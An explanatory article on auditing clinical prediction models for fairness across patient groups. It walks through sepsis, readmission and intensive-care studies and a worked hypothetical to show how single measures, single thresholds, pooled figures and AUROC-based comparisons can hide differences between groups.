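# Auditing clinical prediction models for fairness: comparing patient groups across many measures and decision thresholds

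## Risk scores, decision thresholds and what a fairness audit compares

A clinical prediction model is an equation or piece of software that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate the probability of an outcome. This estimate is the patient's risk score. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, distinguish diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate the chance that a patient will develop an outcome over a set period.

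In 2025, 70% of US hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks or likely course (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Most hospitals with predictive AI used models from their electronic health record supplier, and more than half had also developed some of their own.

A model can work well on average but badly for some patients. A fairness audit is a planned comparison of how one fixed model behaves in different patient groups, and it ends in conclusions about whether and how to use the model.

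### From a score to an action

A risk score affects a patient's care only when it is linked to an action, usually through a decision threshold. Patients who score at or above the threshold get the alert, test or drug.

The 2026 US cholesterol guideline, for example, uses the PREVENT equations to help decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. The equations estimate a person's probability of a heart attack or stroke within ten years from age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes, smoking, kidney function and a few other factors. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the guideline recommends treatment at a risk of 5% or above and calls it reasonable from 3% up to 5% after a discussion with the patient. Two people with risks of 4.9% and 5.1% therefore get different advice, although their risks are almost the same.

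Choosing a threshold is a medical judgement about harm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every cancer that is correctly treated with extensive surgery. Clinicians from different countries consider thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. This span is the threshold range, within which careful surgeons can choose different thresholds.

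Changing the threshold or the model also changes who gets treated. Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, compared the new guideline with its predecessor, which used older equations and a 7.5% threshold. At the new 5% threshold, they estimated that 3.0 million fewer adults would be taking a statin or have a recommendation to take one. The share fell by about 4 percentage points among men and among Black adults, fell by 1.5 points among White adults, and rose slightly among women. Under the guideline's looser criteria, which add a 3% threshold and a 30-year risk estimate for younger adults, the total rose by 20.8 million, with increases in every racial group and the smallest among Black adults. Diao and colleagues counted recommendations but did not follow anyone to see who had a heart attack, so they could not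 tell whether a group lost treatment it needed or treatment it could do without.

### The two-by-two table

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, supplies a good example because so many hospitals screen for it by computer. The record company Epic sells a sepsis model, now in its second version, that scores every patient from 0 to 100 every fifteen minutes. When the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. (A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis, so this is a risk score only in a loose sense.)

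Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the model silently in three Boston-area hospitals, with no alerts reaching the staff, and set the threshold at 25. They covered 31,951 hospital stays. Sorting each stay by whether the model flagged it and whether sepsis followed gives four cells:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
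|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 650 (true positives) | about 3,830 (false positives) | about 4,480 |
| Not flagged | 399 (false negatives) | about 27,070 (true negatives) | about 27,470 |
| All stays | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

The rounded counts follow from the rates that Tuttle and colleagues published. Every measure of error at a threshold is calculated from these four cells, and the measures differ only in which patients the denominator includes.

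| Measure | What it is | Sepsis alert at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all stays with sepsis | 3.3% |
| Flag rate | share of all stays that the model flagged | 14.0% |
| Sensitivity | share of stays with sepsis that the model flagged | 62.0% |
| False positive rate | share of stays without sepsis that the model flagged | 12.4% |
| Positive predictive value | share of flagged stays with sepsis | 14.5% |
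| Negative predictive value | share of unflagged stays without sepsis | 98.5% |
| Accuracy | share of all stays that the model put on the right side | 86.8% |

Medical papers often report specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate.

Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both have the same numerator, the 650 flagged stays with sepsis. Sensitivity divides it by all stays with sepsis, a number nobody knows at the time of the alert. Positive predictive value divides it by all flagged stays, which the clinician can see, and Van Calster and colleagues regard it as the more clinically relevant of the two. The model flagged 62% of stays with sepsis and 12.4% of stays without it (the false positive rate), but there were almost thirty stays without sepsis for each one with it, so there were roughly six false alerts for each true one. Positive predictive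 value therefore depends heavily on prevalence, and it will usually differ between two groups with different rates of sepsis.

Accuracy is the least useful figure in the table. A model that never raised an alert would have missed every case, yet its accuracy over these stays would have been 96.7%, much higher than the real model's.

The table also depends on whether each stay or each hourly score counts as one case. Tuttle and colleagues first counted each stay once, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it and the highest score of the entire stay for everyone else. When they judged the scores hour by hour instead, positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. They argue that counting by stay makes the model look better than it is. Counting by stay also matters for comparing groups, because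 patients without sepsis who stay longer have more chances to trigger a false alert.

### Four families of measures

The standard measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; the sepsis model's AUROC was 0.86, counted by stay. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their size or on any threshold. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the model's AUROC unchanged, even though no woman would then score high enough for extensive surgery.

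Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and the observed frequency of the outcome. If a model gives a thousand patients a 10% risk, about a hundred of them should turn out to have the outcome. Measuring calibration doesn't require a decision threshold. In the validation data that Van Calster and colleagues used, ADNEX ranked tumours very well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but it underestimated the risk of cancer. There were 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of its predicted probabilities. This combination of good ranking and poor calibration can occur in one patient group and not in another.

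The rates in the second table above measure errors at a threshold, and all except prevalence change with the threshold. They describe the missed cases and false alarms that patients and staff experience, but they generalize only as far as the threshold does. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the same Epic model in four US health systems, each with its own locally tuned version. The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 in one system to 37 in another.

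Measures of clinical benefit put the errors on a common scale. The usual one is net benefit, which counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, weighted by the harm of unnecessary action. The decision threshold both sorts patients and sets this weight, since a surgeon who operates at a 10% risk of cancer accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. A model's net benefit then has to exceed that of treating everyone and that of treating no one. ADNEX beat both policies across the whole range of thresholds from 5% to 40%. Audits rarely measure clinical benefit, and only one of the 62 fairness metrics that Matos and colleagues collected does so.

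### Groups, and what makes a comparison an audit

A group is a set of patients who share a recorded attribute. Age, sex, race and ethnicity are the common ones; Diao and colleagues added income, insurance and education. A 2024 US federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools", according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. Matos and colleagues note that protected characteristics vary by region, and that some reflect biological differences that legitimately influence health. Sepsis is more common in old people, so a higher flag rate among them is not in itself unfair.

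Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) stress in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that race and gender are social categories, and that an institution may have recorded a person differently from how they would describe themselves. Wong and colleagues used self-reported race, but their "other" category still combined American Indian, Middle Eastern, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients. Comparing groups on one attribute at a time can also hide problems where attributes overlap, so Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting results for intersectional groups, such as older Black women, as well as for single-attribute groups.

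Barocas and colleagues deliberately avoid the word "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination with agreed parties and responsibilities, covering procedures and documents as well as results. They prefer "disaggregated evaluation", which means measuring performance separately for each group. Here, "fairness audit" has the narrower meaning of a disaggregated evaluation that is planned beforehand and ends with a decision about the model.

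Barocas and colleagues' main contribution is a list of the choices involved in any such comparison. These include its goal, who runs it, when, on which part of the system and in what setting, as well as the groups, other factors that might explain a gap, data, measures, statistical analysis and how much to publish. These choices affect the results. For example, Tuttle and colleagues tested the sepsis model while it ran silently, so no alert could change what doctors did. Wong and colleagues tested it in live use, where an alert might prompt the antibiotic and culture orders that their definition of sepsis relied on, a problem they acknowledge. Barocas and colleagues also distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a hypothesis stated in advance and account for other explanations, from exploratory ones, which look for gaps worth closer study. They think most of the famous examples are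 exploratory.

What a fairness audit can examine depends on who carries it out. Developers know their system and can test it before release, but they seldom publish what they find. Outside researchers are more credible to the public but often see only the model's inputs and outputs. Only a hospital can supply data on its own patients and the threshold it uses. In the 2024 survey analysed by ONC, the US government's health information technology office, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for bias, including 57% that had evaluated all or most of them; 21% did not know. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and "evaluated for bias" could mean anything from a brief check to a thorough audit.

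Regulators mostly act by imposing duties on others. A federal court has struck down the gender-identity parts of the Section 1557 rule, but HHS (2026), the US health department, announced in June that the core protections remain in effect. A separate transparency rule was meant to give clinicians enough information to judge an algorithm's fairness themselves, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. ONC has since proposed removing the requirements for "model cards", the summary sheets that describe AI models to their users.

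### How evaluation by group became usual practice

Medical researchers reported results by group before AI researchers did. The US Food and Drug Administration requires drug companies to report clinical trial results separately by race, gender and age. In computing, as Barocas and colleagues recount, researchers had compared face-recognition systems across groups since the early 2000s, but the 2018 Gender Shades study drew wide attention. It found that three commercial gender classifiers made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or darker-skinned people overall, so breaking down the results by gender or skin color alone would have understated the problem.

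A landmark study in health care, by Obermeyer and colleagues, examined a system that US providers used to pick patients for extra care. The system underestimated Black patients' needs because it used predicted health costs as a proxy for health needs, and less money had been spent on people with worse access to care. Reporting guidelines for prediction models followed, including TRIPOD+AI in 2024. Matos and colleagues find that these guidelines are cautious about fairness and give few specifics, which leaves authors to choose their own measures.

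The two sepsis studies show how far those choices can differ. Wong and colleagues reported sepsis prevalence, typical scores and AUROC for each group in what they call a fairness audit, and saw no major deviations. None of these measures depends on a threshold, so they cannot show whether the alert misses more sepsis in one group than another. Tuttle and colleagues reported error rates by group at their threshold of 25 and judged performance similar across races. That is reasonable for sensitivity, which was 63.1% for White patients and 59.7% for Black patients, though the second figure comes from only 77 cases. But among patients without sepsis, the model flagged 15.3% of White patients and 6.0% of Black patients.

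## How one measure at one threshold hides differences between groups

The Boston sepsis alert had almost the same sensitivity for White and Black patients, so an auditor who reported only that measure would have missed a large gap in false positive rates. Such disagreements between measures are hard to explain with real data because groups differ in size, prevalence and illness all at once. An invented example in which only the scores differ is easier to analyze.

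In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom go on to have the outcome. The patients in both groups fall into the same four bands of true risk. Only the model's scores differ.

| Patients in the band | Outcomes | Observed frequency | Score in group A | Score in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 10 | 2.2% | 2% | 1% |
| 290 | 20 | 6.9% | 7% | 2% |
| 165 | 30 | 18.2% | 18% | 7% |
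| 85 | 40 | 47.1% | 47% | 18% |

Group A's scores match the rates at which its patients have the outcome. Group B's patients are just as ill, but the model scores each risk band one step too low, so a patient with a nearly even chance of the outcome gets a score of 18%. A model could make this error if it learned from records in which doctors had diagnosed group B's illnesses less often.

Suppose the clinic acts on scores of 10% or more. In group A, 250 patients score that high (the last two bands of the table), and 70 of them have the outcome. In group B, 85 patients score that high (the last band only), and 40 of them have the outcome.

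| At a 10% threshold | Group A | Group B | Which group looks better served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the outcome | 70 | 40 | |
| Flagged, without the outcome | 180 | 45 | |
| Missed | 30 | 60 | |
| Correctly left alone | 720 | 855 | |
| Accuracy | 79% | 89.5% | B |
| Positive predictive value | 28% | 47% | B |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | B |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.43 | B |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 40% | A |
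| Negative predictive value | 96% | 93.4% | A |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 67.5% | A |

(F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number, their harmonic mean. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.)

The model's accuracy is ten points higher for group B, even though it misses twice as many patients there. Its positive predictive value is also higher for group B, because it flags only the sickest patients in that group, and nearly half of them have the outcome. A clinician who saw only the alerts would find those for group B more trustworthy and would not see the 60 patients the model missed.

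### Two kinds of error in one number

The model makes 210 errors in group A (180 false alarms and 30 missed cases) and 105 in group B (45 false alarms and 60 missed cases). Accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight.

The clinic has already rejected that view by choosing a 10% threshold, which means it treats one missed case as being as bad as nine false alarms, as with ovarian surgery. With that weighting, group A's errors total 450 and group B's total 585, so group B now has the higher total instead of group A.

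Van Calster and colleagues call a measure "proper" if, on average, no model can get a better value than one that uses the correct probabilities. Accuracy, F1 and the other measures calculated from flagged and unflagged patients are not proper at any clinically relevant threshold other than 50% or the prevalence. In the example, accuracy is higher in group B, which has the wrong probabilities, than in group A, which has the correct ones. Flagging nobody would give even higher accuracy, 90% in both groups. Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues reviewed, F1 was the only one that was neither proper nor clearly focused on either statistical performance or the consequences of errors.

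Balanced accuracy favours group A, but partly by luck. It gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which makes sense only when the best threshold equals the prevalence, as in this example, where both are 10%.

Summary measures of the gap between groups can mix errors in the same way. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical risk models, uses the "equalized odds difference", the larger of the gap in sensitivity and the gap in false positive rate. For groups A and B these gaps are 30 and 15 percentage points, so the result is 0.30. That is large enough to raise concern, but an auditor can't tell from it whether the problem is missed cases or false alarms, or which group has it. KAISEN therefore also reports the AUROC gap and two measures of calibration in each group.

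### Prevalence moves some measures by itself

Suppose group A had only 50 outcomes among its 1,000 patients, while the model still flagged 70% of patients with the outcome and 20% of the rest. There would be 35 true alerts and 190 false ones, and positive predictive value would fall from 28% to under 16%. The formula shows why:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

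Two groups can differ in positive predictive value because the model performs differently in them, because the outcome is more common in one, or both. Whatever the cause, staff caring for the group with the lower value see more false alerts for each true one. But if the gap comes from how common the outcome is, retraining the model might not reduce it.

The same issue affects the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), a measure popular in machine learning. The curve plots positive predictive value against sensitivity over all thresholds. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence, but an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, tested a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a patient's first 48 hours. Its AUPRC was 0.62 for White patients, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black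 women. Its AUROC differed much less, at 0.89 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients.

Black patients in that dataset also died less often (9%, against 13% of all patients), which alone would lower their AUPRC. Prevalence probably does not explain the whole gap, because Roller and colleagues ran a significance test in which the model performed better for White patients. The 0.17 difference in AUPRC is still a poor guide to how much better it performed for them.

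One emergency triage model caught 85% of the most urgent cases among women and 87% among men. But when it classified a case as most urgent, it was right 16% of the time for women and 27% for men. A higher rate of false alarms among women would produce that difference, and so would a lower proportion of women whose cases were in fact most urgent.

### When the overall value is an average, and when it isn't

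Hospitals usually first see a single figure for all their patients. In a hospital where nine-tenths of cases are in group A and one-tenth in group B, a model with 70% sensitivity in group A and 40% in group B has an overall sensitivity of 67%, which hides the low sensitivity in group B. Even if the model missed every case in group B, the overall figure would still be 63%. In a second hospital with equal numbers of cases from each group, overall sensitivity would be 55%. Someone comparing the two hospitals might conclude that the model works less well in the second, although its sensitivity for each group is the same in both and only the mix of patients differs.

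Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its overall value is a weighted average of its values in the groups. The idea is familiar from research on treatment effects, and *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) collects several formal versions of it. If the weights are each group's share of the population, the measure is directly collapsible. *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) gives the example of a treatment whose effect is 0.2 in 70% of patients and 0.6 in the other 30%, so the overall effect is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32.

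If a measure of a prediction model's performance is one count divided by another, it is collapsible, meaning that its overall value is an average of the group values, weighted by their denominators. This rule and its exceptions follow from the definitions of the measures.

| Measure | Is the overall value a weighted average of group values? | What gives a group its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, flag rate, prevalence, net benefit | Yes | Its number of patients |
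| Sensitivity | Yes | Its patients with the outcome |
| False positive rate | Yes | Its patients without the outcome |
| Positive predictive value | Yes | Its flagged patients |
| F1 | Yes | Its flagged patients plus its patients with the outcome |
| Balanced accuracy | Not in general | Its two halves need different weights |
| AUROC, AUPRC | No | No set of group weights works in general |

The overall positive predictive value weights each group by its number of alerts, so a group with fewer alerts has less influence on it. With equal numbers of patients from groups A and B, the overall value is 33%, much nearer to A's 28% than to B's 47%, because group A supplies three-quarters of the alerts. Similarly, overall sensitivity weights each group by its number of recorded outcomes, so a group whose illnesses often go unrecorded has less influence on it.

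Overall net benefit weights each group by its size, so a gain in a large group can hide a loss in a small one. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) examines cases in which the model does better than the alternative in one group and worse in another. The overall figure can then favour the wrong policy, particularly if the outcome affects one group's health more than the other's.

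Still, the overall value of a collapsible measure always lies between the values for the best and worst groups, so an overall sensitivity of 55% means that at least one group has a sensitivity of 55% or below.

The overall AUROC is not a weighted average of the group AUROCs and can fall outside their range. In the example, the AUROC is 0.81 in both group A and group B, since the model puts the patients of each group in the same order, but it is 0.79 for all 2,000 patients together. The overall AUROC also compares patients from group A with patients from group B, and the model often ranks these pairs wrongly because group B's scores are too low. The overall AUROC can also be higher than the AUROC in every group. A model that scored patients only by age band would have an AUROC of 0.5 within every band, no better than chance, but could still have a fairly high AUROC overall because older patients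 are more often ill.

A rise in overall AUROC is weak evidence that any particular group is better off. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) tested whether adding training data from other hospitals would improve intensive-care models. At one hospital, overall AUROC rose whichever data the researchers added, but performance for Black patients fell significantly every time.

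### One threshold, one point on a curve

At the 10% threshold, the model has a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 20% in group A, compared with 40% and 5% in group B. If the clinic raised the threshold to 20% for group A alone, both rates would match group B's at 10%. The two groups share one curve of possible trade-offs between sensitivity and false positive rate, but a common threshold puts them at different points on it. The sensitivity gap also changes with the threshold, from 20 points at 5% to 30 points at 10% and 40 points at 20%.

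Some auditors respond by avoiding thresholds. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the AUROC gap as its main fairness measure because that measure doesn't depend on a threshold, and lists as a limitation that it doesn't examine errors at clinical operating points. That audit would find an AUROC gap of zero between groups A and B. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, focus instead on whether predicted risks match observed frequencies within each group. Their approach would identify group B's low scores. Both choices are defensible, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

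### Deaths in intensive care: more measures and smaller groups

In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) show the same thing happening with real patients. They trained a neural network to predict death, using 17,883 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, and tested it on another 4,400 stays, of which 494 ended in death. They compared the original model with four altered versions: one without the demographic inputs, one trained with more weight on some patients than others, one with rescaled probabilities, and one with its last layers retrained on equal numbers from every combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance.

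The reweighted model had excellent accuracy and AUROC, and its false positive rate was close to zero in every group, but its sensitivity was very low. It typically caught about 15% to 45% of deaths, depending on the ethnic group, while the original model and the other versions caught roughly 70% to 96%. The missed deaths had little effect on accuracy because 89% of the test stays ended in survival. Group B in the invented example also has a good AUROC and very few alerts, and the cause is probably the same. The model ranks patients in a sensible order but gives them scores too low for the threshold. A lower threshold might have recovered much of the sensitivity.

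The model with retrained last layers was a milder case. Its typical false positive rate for Medicare patients was 23%, down from 31%, and sensitivity stayed around 80% or higher across the insurance groups. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed death is than a false alarm. Al Noman and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for every version, and they say that choosing a version for actual use would require a clinically meaningful threshold or an explicit weight for each kind of error.

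The retrained model caught 33 of the 41 deaths among Black patients, a sensitivity of 80.5%. It caught 17 of 18 among Black women on Medicare. Among the 106 Black women in the "other" insurance category, it caught 2 of 5. These 106 women make up 22% of the Black patients in the test but only 12% of the deaths, so they have little effect on the sensitivity for Black patients as a whole.

Five deaths are very little evidence, since one more correct alert would have raised that sensitivity from 40% to 60%. The differences in sensitivity among White patients could also be chance, despite the larger numbers. The model caught 28 of 41 deaths among White women with other insurance and 79 of 101 among White men on Medicare. False positive rates are more reliable because most patients survive, leaving hundreds of survivors in each of these two groups. The rates were 15% for the women and 23% for the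 men, compared with 21% for White patients overall.

The finer breakdown revealed a difference that the ethnic averages had hidden. That difference may have more to do with age than with insurance, since Medicare mainly covers people 65 and over, and Al Noman and colleagues did not separate the two. Half of the 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance had five deaths or fewer, so splitting them again by age would leave very few deaths in each group.

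### An audit with one threshold and fixed tolerances

*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (Adisa, 2026) reports a more conventional audit on many more patients. Its models predict unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge, which followed 18% of the 62,285 admissions in the test set. Adisa compared 16 groups by race, age, gender and insurance, allowing a difference between groups of at most 0.05 in AUROC and 10 percentage points in the share of readmissions missed. Every group passed. The largest gaps were 0.030 in AUROC, between insurance types, and 3.4 points in missed readmissions, between racial groups.

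At the chosen threshold of 22.85%, the model missed 37% to 41% of readmissions in each group, and 28% to 30% of its alerts in each group were correct. The figures for Black and White patients were almost identical. The test included 11,299 admissions of Black patients and 41,364 of White patients, so a large gap in either measure would have been easy to see.

Passing shows only that the differences between groups are within the tolerances, so a model can pass while being equally mediocre for everyone. This one misses nearly four in ten readmissions, and its overall figures imply that it would flag about 39% of all discharges, including a third of the patients who aren't readmitted. The tolerances are also generous, since a 10-point gap would mean 100 more missed patients in one group than in another for every 1,000 readmissions in each.

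The choice of threshold is another weakness. Adisa used the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object that this method, like balanced accuracy, treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. For readmissions, the right balance depends on the action taken, and a cheap phone call would justify a very different threshold from a scarce place in a care programme. Adisa reports group results only at this threshold and leaves decision curves to future work.

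There are gaps in the group results even at 22.85%. Adisa gives each group's size, AUROC, share of missed readmissions and positive predictive value, but no confidence intervals, no calibration, and no results for intersectional groups. The calibration curve covers the whole test set. (The audited model is also a different one from the model with the best AUROC, which has no group results at all.)

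The false positive rate is missing too, and nobody can work it out from the figures given. It depends on prevalence:

false positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − positive predictive value) ÷ positive predictive value × prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)

For White patients, sensitivity was 61.4% and positive predictive value was 28.5%. If 15% of them were readmitted, the model flagged 27% of those who were not. If 25% were readmitted, it flagged 51%. Two groups with the same sensitivity and positive predictive value could therefore have false alarm rates that differ almost twofold if their readmission rates differed this much. A column with the number of readmissions in each group would have let readers calculate the false alarm rates.

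## Comparing how well the model ranks patients in each group

Adisa's readmission audit and the live test of Epic's sepsis model both reported AUROC for each group and found small gaps. AUROC is a sensible place to start because it needs no threshold and a difference in prevalence alone doesn't change it. But comparing AUROC between groups would not have revealed the problem with the model that underestimates group B's risk.

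### Counting pairs

Pairing each of the 100 patients in group A who have the outcome with each of the 900 who don't makes 90,000 pairs. A pair earns one point if the patient with the outcome has the higher risk score, half a point if the scores are tied, and nothing otherwise. Group A's AUROC is the average number of points per pair.

| Patients with the outcome | Patients without it who score lower | Patients without it who tie | Points for each | Points in all |
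|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in the top band | 855 | 45 | 877.5 | 35,100 |
| 30 in the third band | 720 | 135 | 787.5 | 23,625 |
| 20 in the second band | 450 | 270 | 585 | 11,700 |
| 10 in the lowest band | 0 | 450 | 225 | 2,250 |

The total is 72,675 points out of 90,000, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. Group B's patients fall into the same bands in the same order, so its table and AUROC are identical. But at any threshold above 1% and up to 47%, the model flags fewer patients with the outcome in group B than in group A.

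Taking ten points off every score in group B, or halving them all, would leave the order of its patients, and so its AUROC, unchanged. The algebra is short for a regression model, as Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Fair Predictions*. Write the score as

score = β₁ × (1 for members of the group, 0 for everyone else) + β₂ × (other risk factors)

When both patients in a pair belong to the group, β₁ appears in both scores and cancels. A developer could therefore set β₁ far too low, underestimating risk for everyone in the group, without changing the group's AUROC.

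### The area between two ROC curves

The ROC curve plots sensitivity against false positive rate over all thresholds, and AUROC is the area under it. Two groups can have the same AUROC even if their curves have different shapes. For example, a model might identify the sickest patients better in one group and separate medium-risk patients better in the other, so the curves cross and the differences in area cancel.

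ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, is an attempt to catch this. Education researchers proposed it in 2019 for models that predict how students will do, as Borchers and Baker (2024) recount in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*. At each false positive rate, take the difference between the two groups' sensitivities, ignore its sign, and add up over the whole curve:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |sensitivity in A − sensitivity in B| d(false positive rate)

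ABROCA is zero for groups A and B because they share one ROC curve and differ only in the threshold that produces each point on it. ABROCA compares groups at equal false positive rates, while a clinic applies the same threshold to both. It can therefore detect a model that separates patients differently in two groups, but like AUROC, it does not detect a shift in one group's scores.

ABROCA has other weaknesses. Dropping the sign means that an auditor can't tell which group does worse, or where on the curve. *Evaluating AI Group Fairness* (2024) gives two invented pairs of curves that have similar ABROCA values although a relative measure of the gap differs between them. The sum also runs over false positive rates above 50%, which few alerts could live with. (The Boston sepsis alert ran at 12.4%.)

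Chance also inflates ABROCA. Borchers and Baker simulated two groups in which a model had the same true ROC curve, with an AUROC of 0.8, so the true ABROCA was zero. They calculated ABROCA 1,000 times for each sample size, and the median was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. Values were higher when the outcome or one of the groups was rare, as in most clinical audits. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) proposes a significance test for ABROCA. Without a check of this kind, a small positive value is weak evidence that the groups' ROC curves differ.

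### Why precision-recall areas mislead

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, has a different fault. It depends on prevalence, the same problem that complicated the comparison of intensive-care deaths. Group A's AUPRC, calculated as average precision, is 0.32. If group A had half as many outcomes and the same ROC curve, its AUPRC would fall to 0.19, even though the model would rank patients just as well.

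Dividing each group's AUPRC by its prevalence, the value expected by chance, does not fix the comparison. The ratio is 3.2 in the group with more outcomes and 3.75 in the group with fewer, so the model now appears to serve the second group better.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains where the dependence comes from. Both measures can be computed by setting the threshold at the score of each patient with the outcome in turn and noting the false positive rate. AUROC is one minus the average of those rates. AUPRC is also one minus an average, but each rate is first divided by the flag rate at its threshold, and the average is multiplied by the share of patients without the outcome. In group A, this division multiplies the false positive rate at the top band's score by almost twelve, because the model flags only 8.5% of patients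 there. At the second band's score, it multiplies the rate by less than two. Correcting a mistake among high scores therefore raises AUPRC more than correcting one among low scores.

This matters most when a developer uses AUPRC to choose between models, since patients with high scores tend to come from the group where the outcome is more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and improved the scores step by step, each time keeping the change that most raised the overall AUPRC. Performance became better in the 5% group than in the 1% group, and in one version of the experiment the AUROC of the 1% group fell. When they chose changes by overall AUROC instead, both groups improved together. Tests on four public datasets, one of them from intensive care, gave similar results where prevalence differed a lot between groups and mixed results where it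 didn't.

Some people want a measure that focuses on the highest scores, for instance when false alarms have serious consequences. McDermott and colleagues accept AUPRC for that purpose if there are no fairness concerns. Van Calster and colleagues are more critical of it because it does not directly account for true negatives, which usually matter in medicine.

### Ranking patients from different groups against each other

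If the clinic offers 85 places in a care programme to the highest-scoring of all 2,000 patients, every place goes to group A, even though group B has 85 patients who are just as ill. AUROC within each group can't reveal this, because it only compares patients in the same group.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed making that comparison directly with the cross-group AUROC. This is the probability that a random patient with the outcome from one group scores higher than a random patient without it from the other. Counting pairs as before gives four values for the example.

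| Patient with the outcome comes from | Against patients without it in A | Against patients without it in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Group B | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Group A's patients with the outcome nearly always outrank group B's patients without it. The reverse comparison is not far above a coin toss.

Each of the four cells holds 90,000 pairs, so the overall AUROC is their plain average, 0.79. With unequal groups, it is a weighted average. A cell's weight is the share of patients with the outcome who come from its row's group, multiplied by the share of patients without the outcome who come from its column's group. If group B had a tenth of the patients with the outcome and a tenth of those without it, the cell with 0.60 would have a weight of 9% and the overall AUROC would be 0.80.

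Kallus and Zhou were responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its developer had defended it partly by arguing that AUROC was about equal for Black and White defendants. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on the same data and compared pairs of defendants across the two groups. In 81% of pairs with a White defendant who did not reoffend and a Black defendant who did, the model ranked the White defendant as safer. In pairs with a Black defendant who did not reoffend and a White defendant who did, it ranked the Black defendant as safer only 60% of the time. The gap was smaller in their medical example, which predicted coronary heart disease in the Framingham study. AUROC was 0.77 for both men and women, and the cross-group values were 0.80 for men with the disease against women without it and 0.74 for women with it against men without it.

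Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues extended the method to outcomes that occur at different times, using the concordance index. This is the probability that, of two patients, the one whose event came first had the higher score. They fitted models of death to records of 7,874 older residents of a Minnesota county, once with sex as a predictor and once without. Within each sex the index was the same either way, 0.60 for men and 0.67 for women, but between the sexes it changed because of β₁. With sex in the model, a man who died before a woman had the higher score 80% of the time, and a woman who died before a man had the higher score 43% of the time. Without sex in the model, the figures were 64% and 63%.

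It helps to read such a table down its columns, because each column compares patients from both groups with the same set of patients. In a stroke model from the same paper, White participants who had strokes were ranked above stroke-free participants less often than Black participants who had strokes were, in comparisons with either group's stroke-free participants (0.75 versus 0.83, and 0.62 versus 0.72). Group B shows the same pattern.

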